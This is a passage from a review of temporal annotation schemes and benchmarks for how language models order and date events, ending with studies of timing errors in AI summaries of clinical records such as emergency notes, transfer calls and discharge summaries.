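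Later in the paper, Styler and colleagues describe the label as a property of symptoms and diseases "rather than of the patient's particular situation" and suggest that software could look it up in a medical vocabulary. That description fits badly with the fever example, where the label depends on one patient's bouts of fever. Looking the label up would also make it much less useful for checking summaries, because a vocabulary can show that vomiting usually comes and goes but not whether a particular patient was well all summer.

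A related attribute, permanence, has the values FINITE and PERMANENT. Multiple sclerosis is PERMANENT, so once a note mentions it, a program should assume it lasts until the end of the patient's timeline. Influenza is FINITE, so if later notes don't mention it, the program should assume the patient recovered. The annotators learned about this attribute but didn't apply it, because it requires medical knowledge. Software was meant to assign it afterwards.

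Permanence is a rule for what to conclude when the record has no further mention of something, and a summarizer has to make the same decision whenever several years pass without a mention. The rule is sensible for diseases but not for their treatment. Multiple sclerosis lasts for life, but a patient may take a particular drug to treat it for six months and never again. A model that applied the rule to the drug as well as the disease would make a continuity error.

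#### How well annotators agreed

Pairs of linguistics students annotated 107 documents about 35 colon cancer patients, and a third person settled their disagreements. Styler and colleagues report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict.

| What the annotators labeled | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Which words are events | 0.79 |
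| Relation to the date of the note | 0.69 |
| Contextual aspect, including INTERMITTENT | 0.99 |
| Which events and times to link | 0.50 |
| Which to link, and with what relation | 0.45 |

Most disagreements about links concerned whether two events needed an explicit link at all, and few concerned which relation it should have.

The agreement score of 0.99 for contextual aspect is weak evidence that people can tell intermittent symptoms from constant ones. Styler and colleagues don't report how many events the annotators marked as INTERMITTENT. If it was only a few in every hundred, two annotators who never used the label would agree almost every time. Alpha should correct for this, and the correction is usually large when nearly every item has the same label. Here the alpha of 0.993 is almost the same as the uncorrected score of 0.995, so the alpha probably doesn't account for how common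 the default label was.

*Clinical TempEval* (Bethard, Pustejovsky and colleagues, 2014) describes a planned competition to test how well programs could label events and times in the THYME notes. The scoring covered each event's type, polarity, degree and modality but left out contextual aspect, so a program could ignore the difference between intermittent and constant symptoms without losing points.

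E3C, another collection of annotated clinical texts, keeps THYME's INTERMITTENT label. Its list of tags, from the Italian research institute FBK, also includes both values of permanence and the REINITIATES link for something that starts again. THYME has aspectual links too, so an annotator using either scheme can mark that a symptom comes and goes, and separately that a treatment resumed.

#### Why the label doesn't record episodes

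INTERMITTENT is a single value attached to an event, and it indicates only that the symptom was not continuous. Suppose three patients have each "been vomiting since June", according to their notes. One vomits every morning, another vomits every few weeks, and the third had a bad week in June and another in October. All three get the same tag, which doesn't record the number of episodes, their dates or the length of the gaps.

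A SET such as "twice a day" doesn't help either, because it gives the frequency of doses within a course and could be true of all three of the invented patient's courses. A program given only "took the drug", INTERMITTENT and "twice a day" could not calculate how long the treatment lasted.

Recording the episodes requires a separate event for each, with its own start and end. For the invented patient, that means three events and six dates, which a program can use to calculate the total time on the drug and the length of each gap. TimeML has the tags for this, but someone has to collect the dates from notes written years apart and decide which mentions belong to the same course. The word "drug" refers to one course in the notes from February and March 2014 and to another in a note from November 2018.

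### Later schemes and what they leave out

The later schemes mostly try to solve two other problems: annotators skip most pairs of events, and they often disagree about the rest.

Both problems affected TimeBank, a collection of 183 news articles with TimeML tags, whose annotators marked only the relations they considered important. *TIMELINE* (2023) reports that agreement was only about 55%, partly because the rules didn't specify which events to pair. *An Annotation Framework for Dense Event Ordering* reports 71%. The first figure probably measures whether annotators linked the same events, and the second whether they chose the same relation.

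Skipped pairs also make the labels hard to use. If a pair has no link, either the annotator decided that the text doesn't determine the order or the annotator never considered the pair. A summary that states an order is unfaithful in the first case but may be correct in the second.

#### TimeBank-Dense

*An Annotation Framework for Dense Event Ordering* solves this with a tool that requires annotators to label every pair of events and times within a sentence or in neighboring sentences, and to relate each event and time to the document's date. The six labels are before, after, includes, is included, simultaneous and vague. The tool also fills in the relations that follow from each new label, which prevents contradictions. The resulting corpus, TimeBank-Dense, has 12,715 relations in 36 news articles.

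Annotators were supposed to choose a specific relation if they were 80% confident that the writer intended it, but they had different ideas of what 80% meant. Average agreement was 65.1%, and 46% of the final labels were "vague".

The breakdown for the two main annotators is more encouraging than the average. They labeled about 9,280 pairs and disagreed on about 3,250. In three-quarters of these disagreements, one annotator chose "vague" and the other chose a specific relation. In only 39 pairs did one choose "before" and the other "after". So people rarely infer opposite orders from the same news story, but they often disagree about whether the story gives enough information to determine the order. An auditor can probably trust human judgments that a summary has reversed two events, but judgments that the source left the order open are much less certain.

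The restriction to neighboring sentences is a serious limitation for long histories. If a patient's file mentions the first course of a drug on page 3 and the second on page 200, this method would not link them directly.

#### MATRES

MATRES gets much higher agreement between annotators by having them make fewer judgments. *A Multi-Axis Annotation Scheme for Event Temporal Relations* (Ning, Wu and Roth, 2018) separates events that belong to the main story from intentions, opinions and hypotheses, and compares only events of the same kind. In "police tried to restore order", the trying belongs to the main story but restoring order is an intention, so annotators don't have to decide whether restoring order came before or after a killing in the next sentence.

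The scheme also compares only the starts of events. In a trial with paid online workers, Ning and colleagues found that ends were far harder:

| | Comparing starts | Comparing ends |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who passed the qualifying test | 50% | 11% |
| Accuracy against expert labels | 67% | 37% |
| Average time per answer | 33 seconds | 52 seconds |

They suggest that durations are often fuzzy, or that writers leave them out because readers already know, for example, that college takes four years.

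With these changes, two experts reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, another measure that corrects for chance. Earlier schemes had values in the 0.60s. The experts were tested on about 400 relations, after removing every event that either of them thought didn't belong to the main story, so some of the improvement comes from leaving out hard cases. Ignoring when events end also made many unclear relations clear. MATRES gives a definite order to 608 of 800 pairs that TimeBank-Dense labels "vague".

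MATRES orders events only by when they start, which makes it poorly suited to checking summaries. The invented patient started the drug in 2009 and lost the job in 2012. These events start in the same order whether treatment lasted six months or ten years, so MATRES can't detect a continuity error or a wrong end date. The scheme also keeps recurring events, such as a shuttle that leaves at 6:30 every morning, off the main timeline, so its annotators would probably leave off a twice-daily drug too.

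#### NarrativeTime and continuous scales

In *NarrativeTime* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2024), annotators place events on a timeline instead of comparing them in pairs. A program then derives the relation between every pair from the timeline. Two annotators marked up the 36 TimeBank-Dense articles this way. Each produced 102,313 relations, about eight times as many as in the original annotation, and their agreement was 0.68 (alpha).

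Annotators also record whether the text gives an event's limits. A "bounded" event fits between its neighbors on the timeline. An "unbounded" event overlaps another, but its start and end are unknown. For example, if Mary goes to a coffee shop, finds John working there and leaves, John's work is unbounded because he may have started hours earlier and continued long after. The distinction is useful for finding span errors, such as a summary that gives a drug treatment an end date when the note shows only that the patient was taking the drug on the day of a visit.

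People find it hard to distinguish bounded from unbounded events. In an earlier paper on *NarrativeTime*, Rogers, Smelkov and Rumshisky (2019) reported a kappa of 0.58 for a pilot on 3,500 words of fiction, and confusion between the two types was a major source of disagreement. Annotating a 350-word text took just under half an hour. At that pace, a medical file of 100,000 words would take about 140 hours, which helps explain why annotated collections consist of short documents.

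NarrativeTime has a type for things that hold throughout a story, such as "John is dark-haired". The program treats these as simultaneous with every other event. If an annotator gave "the patient takes the drug" this type, the labels themselves would contain the continuity error.

Vashishtha and colleagues (2019) used a continuous scale. As Rogers and colleagues describe it, annotators saw two neighboring sentences at a time and built a small timeline of the events in them. Agreement on the relations, measured as a rank correlation, was 0.67. The project also collected judgments about how long events were likely to last. These judgments keep the information about length that MATRES drops, but they are estimates from general knowledge. Someone might reasonably guess that a course of a drug lasts six months, when the invented patient's second course lasted three.

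#### Anchoring events to the calendar

Viani, Tissot and colleagues (2019), in *Annotating Temporal Information in Clinical Notes for Timeline Reconstruction*, annotated medical reports with TimeML time expressions and concluded that the tags were not well suited to building patient timelines. A timeline needs each event at an absolute point in time, so they proposed a new scheme called CALEX, for "calendar expression".

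Relative dates are hard to annotate because they can count from different starting points. *Normalization of Relative and Incomplete Temporal Expressions in Clinical Narratives* (Sun, Rumshisky and Uzuner, 2015) gives the example of a patient who had heart surgery on April 26, 2017. The note then mentions "the next day", which is April 27, and "postoperative day two", which is April 28 because it counts from the operation. Counting from the last date in the text would give April 29.

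Sun and colleagues therefore record the date each such expression counts from and whether the expression falls before, after or on that date. The starting date is usually the date of the document or section, the previous time expression, or the last full date in the text. An auditor could use labels like these to find anchoring errors and work out how they arose, because a wrong starting date produces a predictable wrong answer.

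### Which scheme can reveal which error

The table shows what each scheme's tags could reveal if an annotator applied them correctly to both the source and the summary. The agreement figures above aren't directly comparable, because the projects used different measures and kinds of text. Still, MATRES, the scheme with the highest agreement on relations, omits the information needed to find continuity and span errors.

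| Scheme | Continuity error | Order error | Span error | Anchoring error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeML and ISO-TimeML | Yes, if each episode has its own instance or the text marks the restart | Yes, for linked events | Yes, if the text gives a length or both ends | Yes |
| THYME | Yes, if the text marks the restart; otherwise only a hint, from INTERMITTENT and the dates of notes | Partly, since most links are containers | Partly, from links for starts and ends | Yes |
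| E3C | As in THYME | Yes, for linked events | Partly, from links for starts and ends | Yes |
| TimeBank-Dense | No | Yes, in nearby sentences | Only if one event or period contains another | Yes, for nearby dates |
| MATRES | No | Yes, for starts | No | No |
| NarrativeTime | Only if each episode is a separate event | Yes, throughout the text | Partly, by showing which limits are unknown | Yes |
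| Vashishtha and colleagues | No | Yes, in neighboring sentences | Only roughly, from likely durations | No |
| CALEX | No | Only through dates | Only through dates | Yes |

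## How well models recover event order and timing from text

Annotating long files by hand is too slow, so checking many summaries requires a program that finds events and works out their timing. A model also needs this ability to write accurate summaries. If it can't tell from the invented patient's file whether the job loss came before the divorce, it can only guess at their order.

Temporal relation extraction is the usual test. The model gets a text with the events already marked and labels the order or overlap of each pair, for example as "before" or "during". Researchers then compare its labels with reference labels.

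A text with n events has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of events, so 1,000 events make 499,500 pairs. Until recently, most researchers asked models about one pair at a time. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Eirew, Bar and Dagan (2025) found that this method, using GPT-4o, took an average of 420 seconds and $0.70 for a news article with 15 to 18 marked events. At the same rate per pair, a medical file with 1,000 events would take about three weeks and cost about $3,000, and each question would also have to include a much longer text.

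Most papers report an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are correct) with recall (the share of the gold labels the model finds) and is high only when both are high.

### Results from 2023 and 2024

The first results for chatbots were poor. In *Zero-shot Temporal Relation Extraction with ChatGPT*, Yuan, Xie and Ananiadou (2023) tested an early version of ChatGPT without any worked examples ("zero-shot") and compared it with smaller programs that other researchers had trained on labeled texts.

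| Benchmark | ChatGPT's best F1 | Best trained program's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| MATRES (events in the same or neighboring sentences) | 0.524 | 0.882 |
| TimeBank-Dense (the same, with more relations) | 0.370 | 0.849 |
| TDDMan (events that may be far apart) | 0.243 | 0.563 |

ChatGPT did best when the researchers asked a separate yes-or-no question about each relation between two events, but its answers often contradicted each other. Sometimes it answered that the text didn't show whether one event came before another. When the researchers then asked about a different relation between the same two events, it chose a definite relation in 84% of cases, and 96% of those choices were wrong.

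Kougia, Sedova and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing zero-shot temporal relation extraction on clinical notes using temporal consistency*, ran a similar test on 310 hospital discharge summaries. The best of their five models, Llama 2, reached an F1 of 0.620 with help from a fallback rule based on the order of the text. A trained program had scored 0.820. These models are long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but later models also contradicted themselves.

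### Asking the same question another way

Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o pairs of opposite questions, such as whether a couple married before they moved to Maine and whether they married after. GPT-4o answered 86.4% of 448 such questions correctly, but it got at least one question wrong in 20.1% of the pairs.

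That second figure combines two kinds of failure. The 448 questions form 224 pairs. GPT-4o gave about 61 wrong answers across 45 pairs, so it missed both questions in about 16 pairs and only one in about 29. If the correct answers in each pair are one "yes" and one "no", missing one question means the model contradicted itself by giving the same answer to "before" and "after". Missing both means it consistently got the order backwards. Asking every question both ways would reveal the roughly 29 contradictions but not the roughly 16 consistent mistakes.

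Kim and Hwang reduced the failures by prompting the model to write the opposite question, answer it, and then answer the original question with both in context. The share of pairs with an error fell from 20.1% to 8.0%. On a set of short stories in which some events are only implied, it fell from 27.0% to 17.6%. The method helped much less with questions that involve specific dates, which depend more on arithmetic.

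GPT-4o did worse on a question set that also covers how long events last and how often they happen. It made at least one mistake in 60.5% of the question groups. That figure overstates how often it makes mistakes, because a group can contain up to 19 candidate answers and one mistake fails the whole group.

According to Sakhawat and colleagues, *Temporal Token Matters* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also shows that models change their answers when someone rephrases the same question about order. So one yes-or-no answer from a model is weak evidence that a summary has two events in the right order.

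### Labeling every pair in one answer

Asking about pairs separately is expensive, and it also invites contradictions, since the model never sees its other answers. Eirew and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o label the whole text at once:

1. GPT-4o reads the document, in which each event has a number, and writes out the timeline in ordinary prose.
2. It then labels every pair of events as "before", "after", "equal" or "vague".
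3. The researchers run these two steps five times and count how often each pair gets each label.
4. An optimization program finds the set of labels that best fits the counts and contains no contradictions.

The OmniTemp corpus was built to provide a time-order label for every pair of events in a text, which MATRES and TimeBank-Dense lack. It contains 30 news summaries of about 500 words each, all written by people. Three annotators chose the most important events in each summary and labeled every pair, which gave 470 events and 3,483 relations. Their agreement was 0.72 (kappa).

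| Method on OmniTemp | F1 | Contradictions per document | Seconds per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair at a time | 0.672 | 29 | 420 |
| All pairs in one answer | 0.623 | 10 | 60 |
| Timeline first, then all pairs | 0.685 | 7 | 70 |
| Same, majority vote of five runs | 0.724 | 9 | 350 |
| Same, with contradictions removed | 0.745 | 0 | 354 |
| Best trained program | 0.807 | | |

Asking the model for the labels directly was fast but less accurate than asking about each pair of events. Having it write a timeline first made it more accurate than asking about each pair, and added only ten seconds. The full method came fairly close to the accuracy of the best trained program, which used labeled examples and a large database of common-sense knowledge.

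Results were weaker on other datasets, including MATRES, where the full method scored 0.630 and the best trained program scored 0.806. Eirew and colleagues attribute part of this gap to inconsistent gold labels, since MATRES and TimeBank-Dense cover the same articles but their labels often differ on which event pairs are "vague" or "equal". A program trained on a corpus can learn its labeling conventions, which a model that has never seen the corpus can't do.

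OmniTemp is unusually relevant because its texts are summaries. But like MATRES, it compares only when events start, and its annotators left out recurring events.

### All 13 relations in 360 narratives

In October 2026, Sakhawat and colleagues set a much harder task. Their 360 narratives contain 7,627 events, which form 101,880 pairs. The median narrative has 241 words and 17 events. Only 22 mention a year or a day of the month, so a reader has to work out nearly all of the order and timing from phrases such as "two weeks after" and from verb tenses.

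Each model had to return a complete grid, with a row and a column for every event and one of Allen's 13 relations in every cell. Each pair of events appears twice, once in each direction. The researchers scored one half of the grid against the gold labels and used the other half to check whether the model's answers were consistent.

| Model | Macro-F1 | Accuracy on all pairs | Share of pairs answered | Accuracy on answered pairs |
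|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.270 | 0.452 | 0.600 | 0.753 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.215 | 0.350 | 0.481 | 0.728 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0.128 | 0.328 | 0.577 | 0.569 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 0.119 | 0.202 | 0.345 | 0.585 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.049 |
| Always answering "before" | 0.058 | 0.607 | 1.000 | 0.607 |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the 13 relations, so rare relations count as much as common ones. The last row shows why the researchers preferred it to accuracy. A program that always answers "before" is right for 60.7% of the pairs, a higher accuracy than any of the models. But its F1 is about 0.755 for "before" and zero for the other 12 relations, so its macro-F1 is 0.058.

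Judging by their names and prices, most of these models are small or fast versions, so the strongest models would probably do better. The whole experiment cost $8.84, and the scores come from a single run with a single prompt.

#### Rows of the wrong length

Much of the deficit came from miscounted symbols rather than from misunderstanding time. In a narrative with 20 events, every row of the grid needs exactly 20 symbols. If a model writes 21, a program can't identify the extra one, and every symbol after it may be in the wrong column. The researchers had decided in advance to discard rows of the wrong length and count their pairs as wrong. They discarded 18.3% of the rows that DeepSeek's model wrote, and more than three-quarters of those were off by a single symbol.

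Performance was worst on long narratives. DeepSeek's model answered at least 96.8% of the pairs in narratives with 8 to 15 events, but only 33.6% in those with more than 40. It also ran out of space before finishing 30.3% of its answers on the longest narratives.

The researchers later found a way to recover part of a faulty row. Their program aligns the row with the columns from the left, then from the right, and keeps the cells where both alignments give the same symbol. For example, one extra "before" in a long run of them doesn't affect most of the run. The program also fills gaps from the other half of the grid. With these repairs, DeepSeek's model answered 83.6% of the pairs, its macro-F1 rose to 0.301, and its accuracy was about the same as always answering "before".

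A summarizer never has to write a grid with 6,000 cells, so this failure doesn't apply to summaries. Accuracy on the pairs that models answered is a better guide, although it overstates their ability because a large share of the answers come from short, easy narratives. On the 22,665 pairs that the four better models all answered, DeepSeek's model was right 80.5% of the time, compared with 61.5% for always answering "before".

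#### Overlaps and flashbacks

The models rarely recognized partial overlap, where one event starts before another and ends partway through it. No model had an F1 above 0.07 for overlap in either direction, while DeepSeek's model scored 0.65 for "before" and about 0.4 for "during" and "contains". When the first event overlapped the second, DeepSeek's model labeled the pair "before" 24% of the time. In a life history, that mistake would turn "started the new job while still working at the old one" into "left the old job, then started the new one".

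Overlaps make up only 2.5% of the pairs, so the exact scores are uncertain. But the mistake fits a wider pattern. In 68% to 74% of their wrong answers, the four better models misjudged whether the first event had ended when the second began. Stories seldom give end dates, and the MATRES annotation trials showed that people also find it hard to judge when events end.

The models were also weak on flashbacks. Besides the meaning of the text, they had two cues to the order of events: the order of the sentences and the order of the event list in the prompt. When at most one cue was misleading, DeepSeek's model got 91% to 92% of before-and-after pairs right. When both cues put the later event first, it got 74% right, and GPT-6-Luna fell to 71%. Gemini's model seemed to rely only on the list, and got only 38% right when the list was misleading but the sentence order wasn't.

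The flashback result is hard to apply to summaries because nobody gives a summarizer a numbered list of events, and a flashback in the text did little harm by itself for the two strongest models. But if a long file has a table of contents or a problem list that puts events in the same wrong order as the notes, the model might face the same combination of cues.

### Consistent answers that are wrong

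Consistency can be checked without gold labels, but the evidence is mostly against using it as a stand-in for accuracy. DeepSeek's model got a quarter of its answers wrong, even though it contradicted itself in only 0.3% of the pairs that it answered in both directions, and the labels within 212 of its 242 complete sets could all be true together.

Kougia and colleagues found that consistency and accuracy diverged even more. Llama 2 was most consistent when it answered all the questions about a pair together, but its F1 was only 0.367. Answering them one by one raised its F1 to 0.615, though it often accepted several incompatible relations for the same pair.

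Removing the contradictions didn't help in either study. When Kougia and colleagues forced the second set of answers to be consistent, the F1 fell from 0.615 to 0.549. When Sakhawat and colleagues did the same for DeepSeek's model, its accuracy on the pairs it had answered changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Accuracy on all pairs rose from 0.452 to 0.591, but only because the program also had to fill in the pairs the model had left blank. Labeling every blank pair "before" instead raised accuracy on all pairs to 0.702.

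A contradiction shows that at least one label is wrong but not which one. Suppose a model puts the job loss before the divorce, the divorce before the new job, and the new job before the job loss. Reversing any one of the three labels removes the contradiction, so a program with no other information may well change a correct label.

Eirew and colleagues ran the model five times, and how often it gave the same label shows how sure it is. If it gave one label five times and another only three times, the program can change the less certain label. This extra information probably explains why their last step raised the score from 0.724 to 0.745.

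Sakhawat and colleagues also checked whether models fail at composition, the step of inferring one relation from two others. Among events two or more sentences apart, DeepSeek had two correct labels that would have settled the answer for only 4.4% of the pairs it got wrong, compared with 78.1% of the pairs it got right. So the errors came mostly from misreading the text, which more logical inference can't fix, though clearer dates might.

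### When the text gives dates

*ChronoSense* (Islakoglu and Kalo, 2025) required almost no reading comprehension. It gave seven models two events with their start and end years, such as the fourth cholera pandemic (1863 to 1875) and World War II (1939 to 1945), and asked whether a given Allen relation held between them. The answer was always true or false, so guessing would score 0.50.

GPT-4o averaged 0.87 across the 13 relations with no examples and 0.95 with three. It scored 0.88 on "overlaps", the relation that later models almost never found in narratives. The comparison is rough, since answering true or false is much easier than choosing among 13 labels, but it suggests that models can compare intervals well enough once they have the end points. When the researchers replaced the event names with "Event A" and "Event B", GPT-4o's average fell from 0.87 to 0.78, so it may have been relying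 partly on memorized facts about famous events.

They also tested simple arithmetic about a single event. Given its start and length, when did it end? Was it going on in a particular year? If it happens every 12 years, did it happen in 1921? GPT-4o scored only 0.55 when it answered directly, but 0.99 when the prompt told it to think step by step. (The same instruction lowered its score on the 13 relations to 0.65, perhaps partly because the researchers cut off long answers.)

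Real texts rarely provide such tidy dates. Sakhawat and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers rewrote the dates in biographies as relative expressions, and both people and most models then ordered the events less accurately. Partial dates may not help much, since models tested on Sakhawat and colleagues' own narratives did no better on events described alongside words like "Tuesday" or "July" than on events without them.

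#### Putting each event on a timeline

Another approach is to have the model date every event and then sort the events by date. This takes one answer per event, so the work grows linearly with the number of events rather than quadratically. The resulting order is also always internally consistent.

*Reconstructing Sepsis Trajectories from Clinical Case Reports using LLMs* (Noroozizadeh and Weiss, 2025) used language models to extract timelines from 2,139 published case reports about patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model lists each finding with its time in hours from the patient's admission to the hospital. For example, a fever that began three days before admission gets −72. Clinicians annotated 3,229 events by hand in 40 of the reports, and the researchers compared the models' timelines with these annotations.

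| Model | Clinicians' events found | Pairs in the right order (median report) | Median timing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 96.5% | 4 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 89.2% | 16 hours |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 90.8% | 24 hours |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 85.6% | 84 hours |

GPT-5's score is far higher than any in the narrative tests, and some of its remaining disagreement with the clinicians may not be error. When two clinicians independently annotated five other reports, they put 91.2% of event pairs in the same order. But the scores for order and timing count only events that both the model and the clinicians listed, so missing the difficult events can raise a model's scores.

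The median errors don't show that the models dated events near the admission more accurately than events months or years away. In one report, the patient died "around 6 months after" a diagnosis of lymphoma, so the model had to date the diagnosis and then add six months. The clinicians put the death at 4,383 hours. DeepSeek-R1 came reasonably close with 4,032, but Llama 3.3 gave 1,440, which is about two months. All the events were still in the right order, so a test of order alone would have missed the four-month error.

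Noroozizadeh and Weiss checked 1,517 events that DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 had listed for ten reports and found none that the models had made up. They conclude that the main failure is often an anchoring error, in which the model gives a real finding the wrong time.

### How much of this applies to summaries

The best of these results are encouraging for short, orderly texts. Ten events in a summary form 45 pairs, and at an error rate of 3.5%, GPT-5 would reverse one or two of them. The number could be lower, because summaries tend to mention major events, which are probably further apart in time and easier to order. It could also be higher, because a case report is a finished account of one illness, while a patient's file contains notes by many people over many years. On a small set of discharge summaries, Llama 3.3 put 76.8% of pairs in the right order, compared with 90.8% on the case reports.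 The annotators of the two sets marked different kinds of events, so the difference in scores may not be due only to the texts.

It is also uncertain how well models order events in long records, since none of these results cover notes that are 200 pages apart. Most of the older scores come from pairs in the same or neighboring sentences, and even the narratives of Sakhawat and colleagues are at most 1,279 words long. The evidence about distance is mixed. When GPT-4o labeled all the OmniTemp pairs in one answer without writing a timeline, its F1 was about ten points (0.10) higher for events in the same or neighboring sentences than for events further apart. When it labeled the pairs one at a time, distance made little difference on OmniTemp, but on another corpus F1 was about eight points lower for the more distant events. Kougia and colleagues found no steady decline in performance as the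 number of characters between events grew.

The tests cover repeated events least well. OmniTemp and MATRES leave them out. The only repeated events in ChronoSense recur at a fixed interval, so it doesn't cover cases like a patient who took a drug in 2009, 2014 and 2018. The narrative test assigns each marked event a single unbroken interval. So none of these scores measures how often a model would make a continuity error.

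The sepsis method comes closest to dealing with this. It records only the start of anything that lasts, but its prompt also tells the model to list when treatments stop. For the invented patient's file, it should produce three starts and three stops, which would make the gaps easy to see. Noroozizadeh and Weiss didn't score stops separately, though, so their results don't show how often a model would find all six events.

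## Errors found in summaries of medical records

In most of the tests described so far, people had marked the events in advance, and the model only had to date them or put them in order. A model that writes a summary also chooses which events to mention and how to phrase their timing. Finding out how often its summaries mislead requires comparing them with their sources. Several teams have done this with medical records, but few set out to count errors about time.

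### Old problems that look new

*Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* tested one-sentence summaries. Emergency physicians often open their notes with a sentence on who the patient is, which past illnesses matter and why the patient has come in. GPT-4o wrote this sentence from up to seven notes, one of each type, which together averaged 5,598 words. The paper's discussion describes the task as combining several hospital admissions, but according to its methods section, the notes came only from the most recent one.

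When the prompt contained no examples, GPT-4o confused past and present in two ways. It presented a chronic condition as a new complaint, which the researchers call "timeline collapse", or an old test result as part of the current visit ("result misattribution"). Timeline collapse could lead a doctor to order tests for a problem that other doctors investigated years ago. Result misattribution could be more dangerous, because a normal result from last year might reassure a doctor about today's chest pain.

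Timeline collapse is an anchoring error, though its name may suggest a continuity error. The summary wrongly attaches a real, long-standing condition to the current visit. Suppose the invented patient has had back pain since 2005 and goes to an emergency department in 2021 with a cough. "Presents with a cough and new back pain" is an example of timeline collapse because it makes the pain look more recent than it is, whereas a continuity error makes a treatment look longer than it was.

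The researchers then added three physician-written examples from similar cases to each prompt. They report that this "substantially reduced" both mistakes but did not eliminate them. They give no error count or rate from before or after the change.

The study measured physicians' opinions of the improved summaries. For 99 emergency visits, 21 emergency physicians compared GPT-4o's sentence with the treating physician's, without knowing which was which. Each visit had one reviewer. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4o's sentences averaged 4.18 for accuracy and the treating physicians' sentences averaged 3.40. The reviewers preferred GPT-4o's sentence in 50 cases and the treating physician's in 38, with 11 ties.

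These ratings are weak evidence about time. The accuracy question covered whether the information was correct and not made up, so a sentence with one wrong date could still score well. The comparison also favored GPT-4o because the reviewers saw only the notes, so a true detail that a treating physician had learned by talking to the patient could look like a mistake. Still, one reviewer preferred GPT-4o's sentence because it "actually gets the date right", which suggests that the physician's did not. Human summaries contain anchoring errors too, and the study didn't count them in either kind of summary.

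Confusion between past and present also appeared in summaries from a cancer care app, where patients record their symptoms, medications and moods between appointments. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 3.7 summarize these entries for clinicians. A Mistral model then graded 103 summaries and gave 23 less than full marks for faithfulness. The researchers, who work for the app's maker, checked those 23 by hand. Wrong dates and sequences were one of the main kinds of error, but the researchers don't report how many there were. One summary listed a chemotherapy appointment as upcoming when the patient had already attended it.

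Another of their examples may be the grader's mistake. The grader flagged a summary that dated an assessment to November 21st because the data gave November 21st, 2025, though the only difference is the missing year. The hand check also left out the 80 summaries with full marks, so it would have missed any time errors in them that the grader did not detect.

Clinicians who tried the app gave some of their lowest ratings to summaries that seemed out of date. Ahmad and colleagues traced this to the lack of any indication of which period the data covered. Even if "low mood" is correct, a clinician can't use it without knowing whether it refers to this week or last spring.

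### Events out of order and times nobody mentioned

In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues (2026) counted errors in the order of events. When a hospital can't provide the urgent procedure a heart attack requires, a physician there phones a cardiologist at a larger hospital to arrange a transfer. The researchers automatically transcribed recordings of 31 such calls from the first half of 2024 and had GPT-4o summarize the transcripts. For each call, two resident physicians from a group of seven listened to the recording and rated the summary.

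Two of the 31 summaries (6.5%, 95% confidence interval about 2% to 21%) put events in the wrong order. Seven (23%, interval about 11% to 40%) gave a time that nobody had mentioned on the call, such as the time of day or how long the chest pain had lasted. These inferred times may have been right, but they are still unfaithful to the call. The prompt encouraged guessing by calling for the number of minutes since the pain started, whether or not anyone had said when it started.

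GPT-4o's summaries also reported plans as events. Several times, the referring physician mentioned considering a drug or having it ready, and the summary listed it as given. The receiving doctor could then withhold a dose the patient still needs.

The counts of timing errors may be too low. They come from raters' optional comments, and nobody checked every event in every summary. One rater commented in unusual detail and often raised problems with timing. If the other six were less thorough, they may not have reported similar mistakes.

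The rating form wouldn't have revealed the timing errors that the comments missed, because none of its eight items deals specifically with time. Wrenn and colleagues adapted the form from an established questionnaire about the quality of medical notes, but dropped the "up-to-date" item because they considered it irrelevant to their project. That is reasonable for a summary of one phone call, but the item might be the most important one for a file that covers ten years. The summaries averaged 4.6 out of 5 for accuracy despite the errors in sequence.

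Some errors are mistakes in simple arithmetic. *Automated generation of discharge summaries* describes 25 German summaries with an average of 2.84 mistakes each. The patient's age was wrong in about a third of the summaries, although the model had both the date of birth and the date of discharge. This is a span error, because age is the length of time since birth. Mistakes also occur within a single day. In *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (2026), one summary placed an episode of high blood pressure in the wrong part of the day.

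### Checking 15,891 dates

Zhang and colleagues made a much more systematic count, using 52 discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves the hospital. The documents averaged 1,774 words, and every patient had at least one psychiatric diagnosis, though it was not always the main reason for the stay. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro split the documents into 15,891 short statements, about 306 per document, and gave each one of four tags.

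| Tag | When it applies | Example, for a stay from January 6 to 10, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| EXACT, with a date | The statement contains a date | "Had knee surgery in 2003" is 2003 |
| APPROX, with a date | The date follows from the admission, the discharge, the patient's birth or another dated event | "Fell five days before admission" is January 1, 2010 |
| PRE ADM, no date | It happened before the stay or was already going on, and no date can be worked out | "Has a history of depression" |
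| INDETERMINATE, no date | None of the other tags fits | "A scan was recommended at some point" |

Reviewers then compared every tag with the source and gave each mistake a code. The most important codes roughly match the errors discussed here.

| Code | Meaning | Closest type |
|---|---|---|
| Tag over-specific | A date where the source supports none | Anchoring error |
| Tag under-specific | No date, although the source allows one | Omission |
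| Date wrong value | Wrong day, month or year | Anchoring error |
| Date too precise | An exact day where the source gives only the month | Anchoring error |
| Date too coarse | Only the month where the source gives the day | Omission |
| Date range wrong | Wrong start or end | Span error |

The reviewers, guided by two psychiatric clinicians, found 629 errors, of which 608 (97%) were about time. These time errors affected 3.8% of the statements. A reviewer who checked only whether each event happened would have missed nearly all the errors.

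Some of the 608 errors would not mislead a reader. The total includes dates that were correct but less precise than they could have been, and the error codes also cover cases where the model confused "exact" with "approximate".

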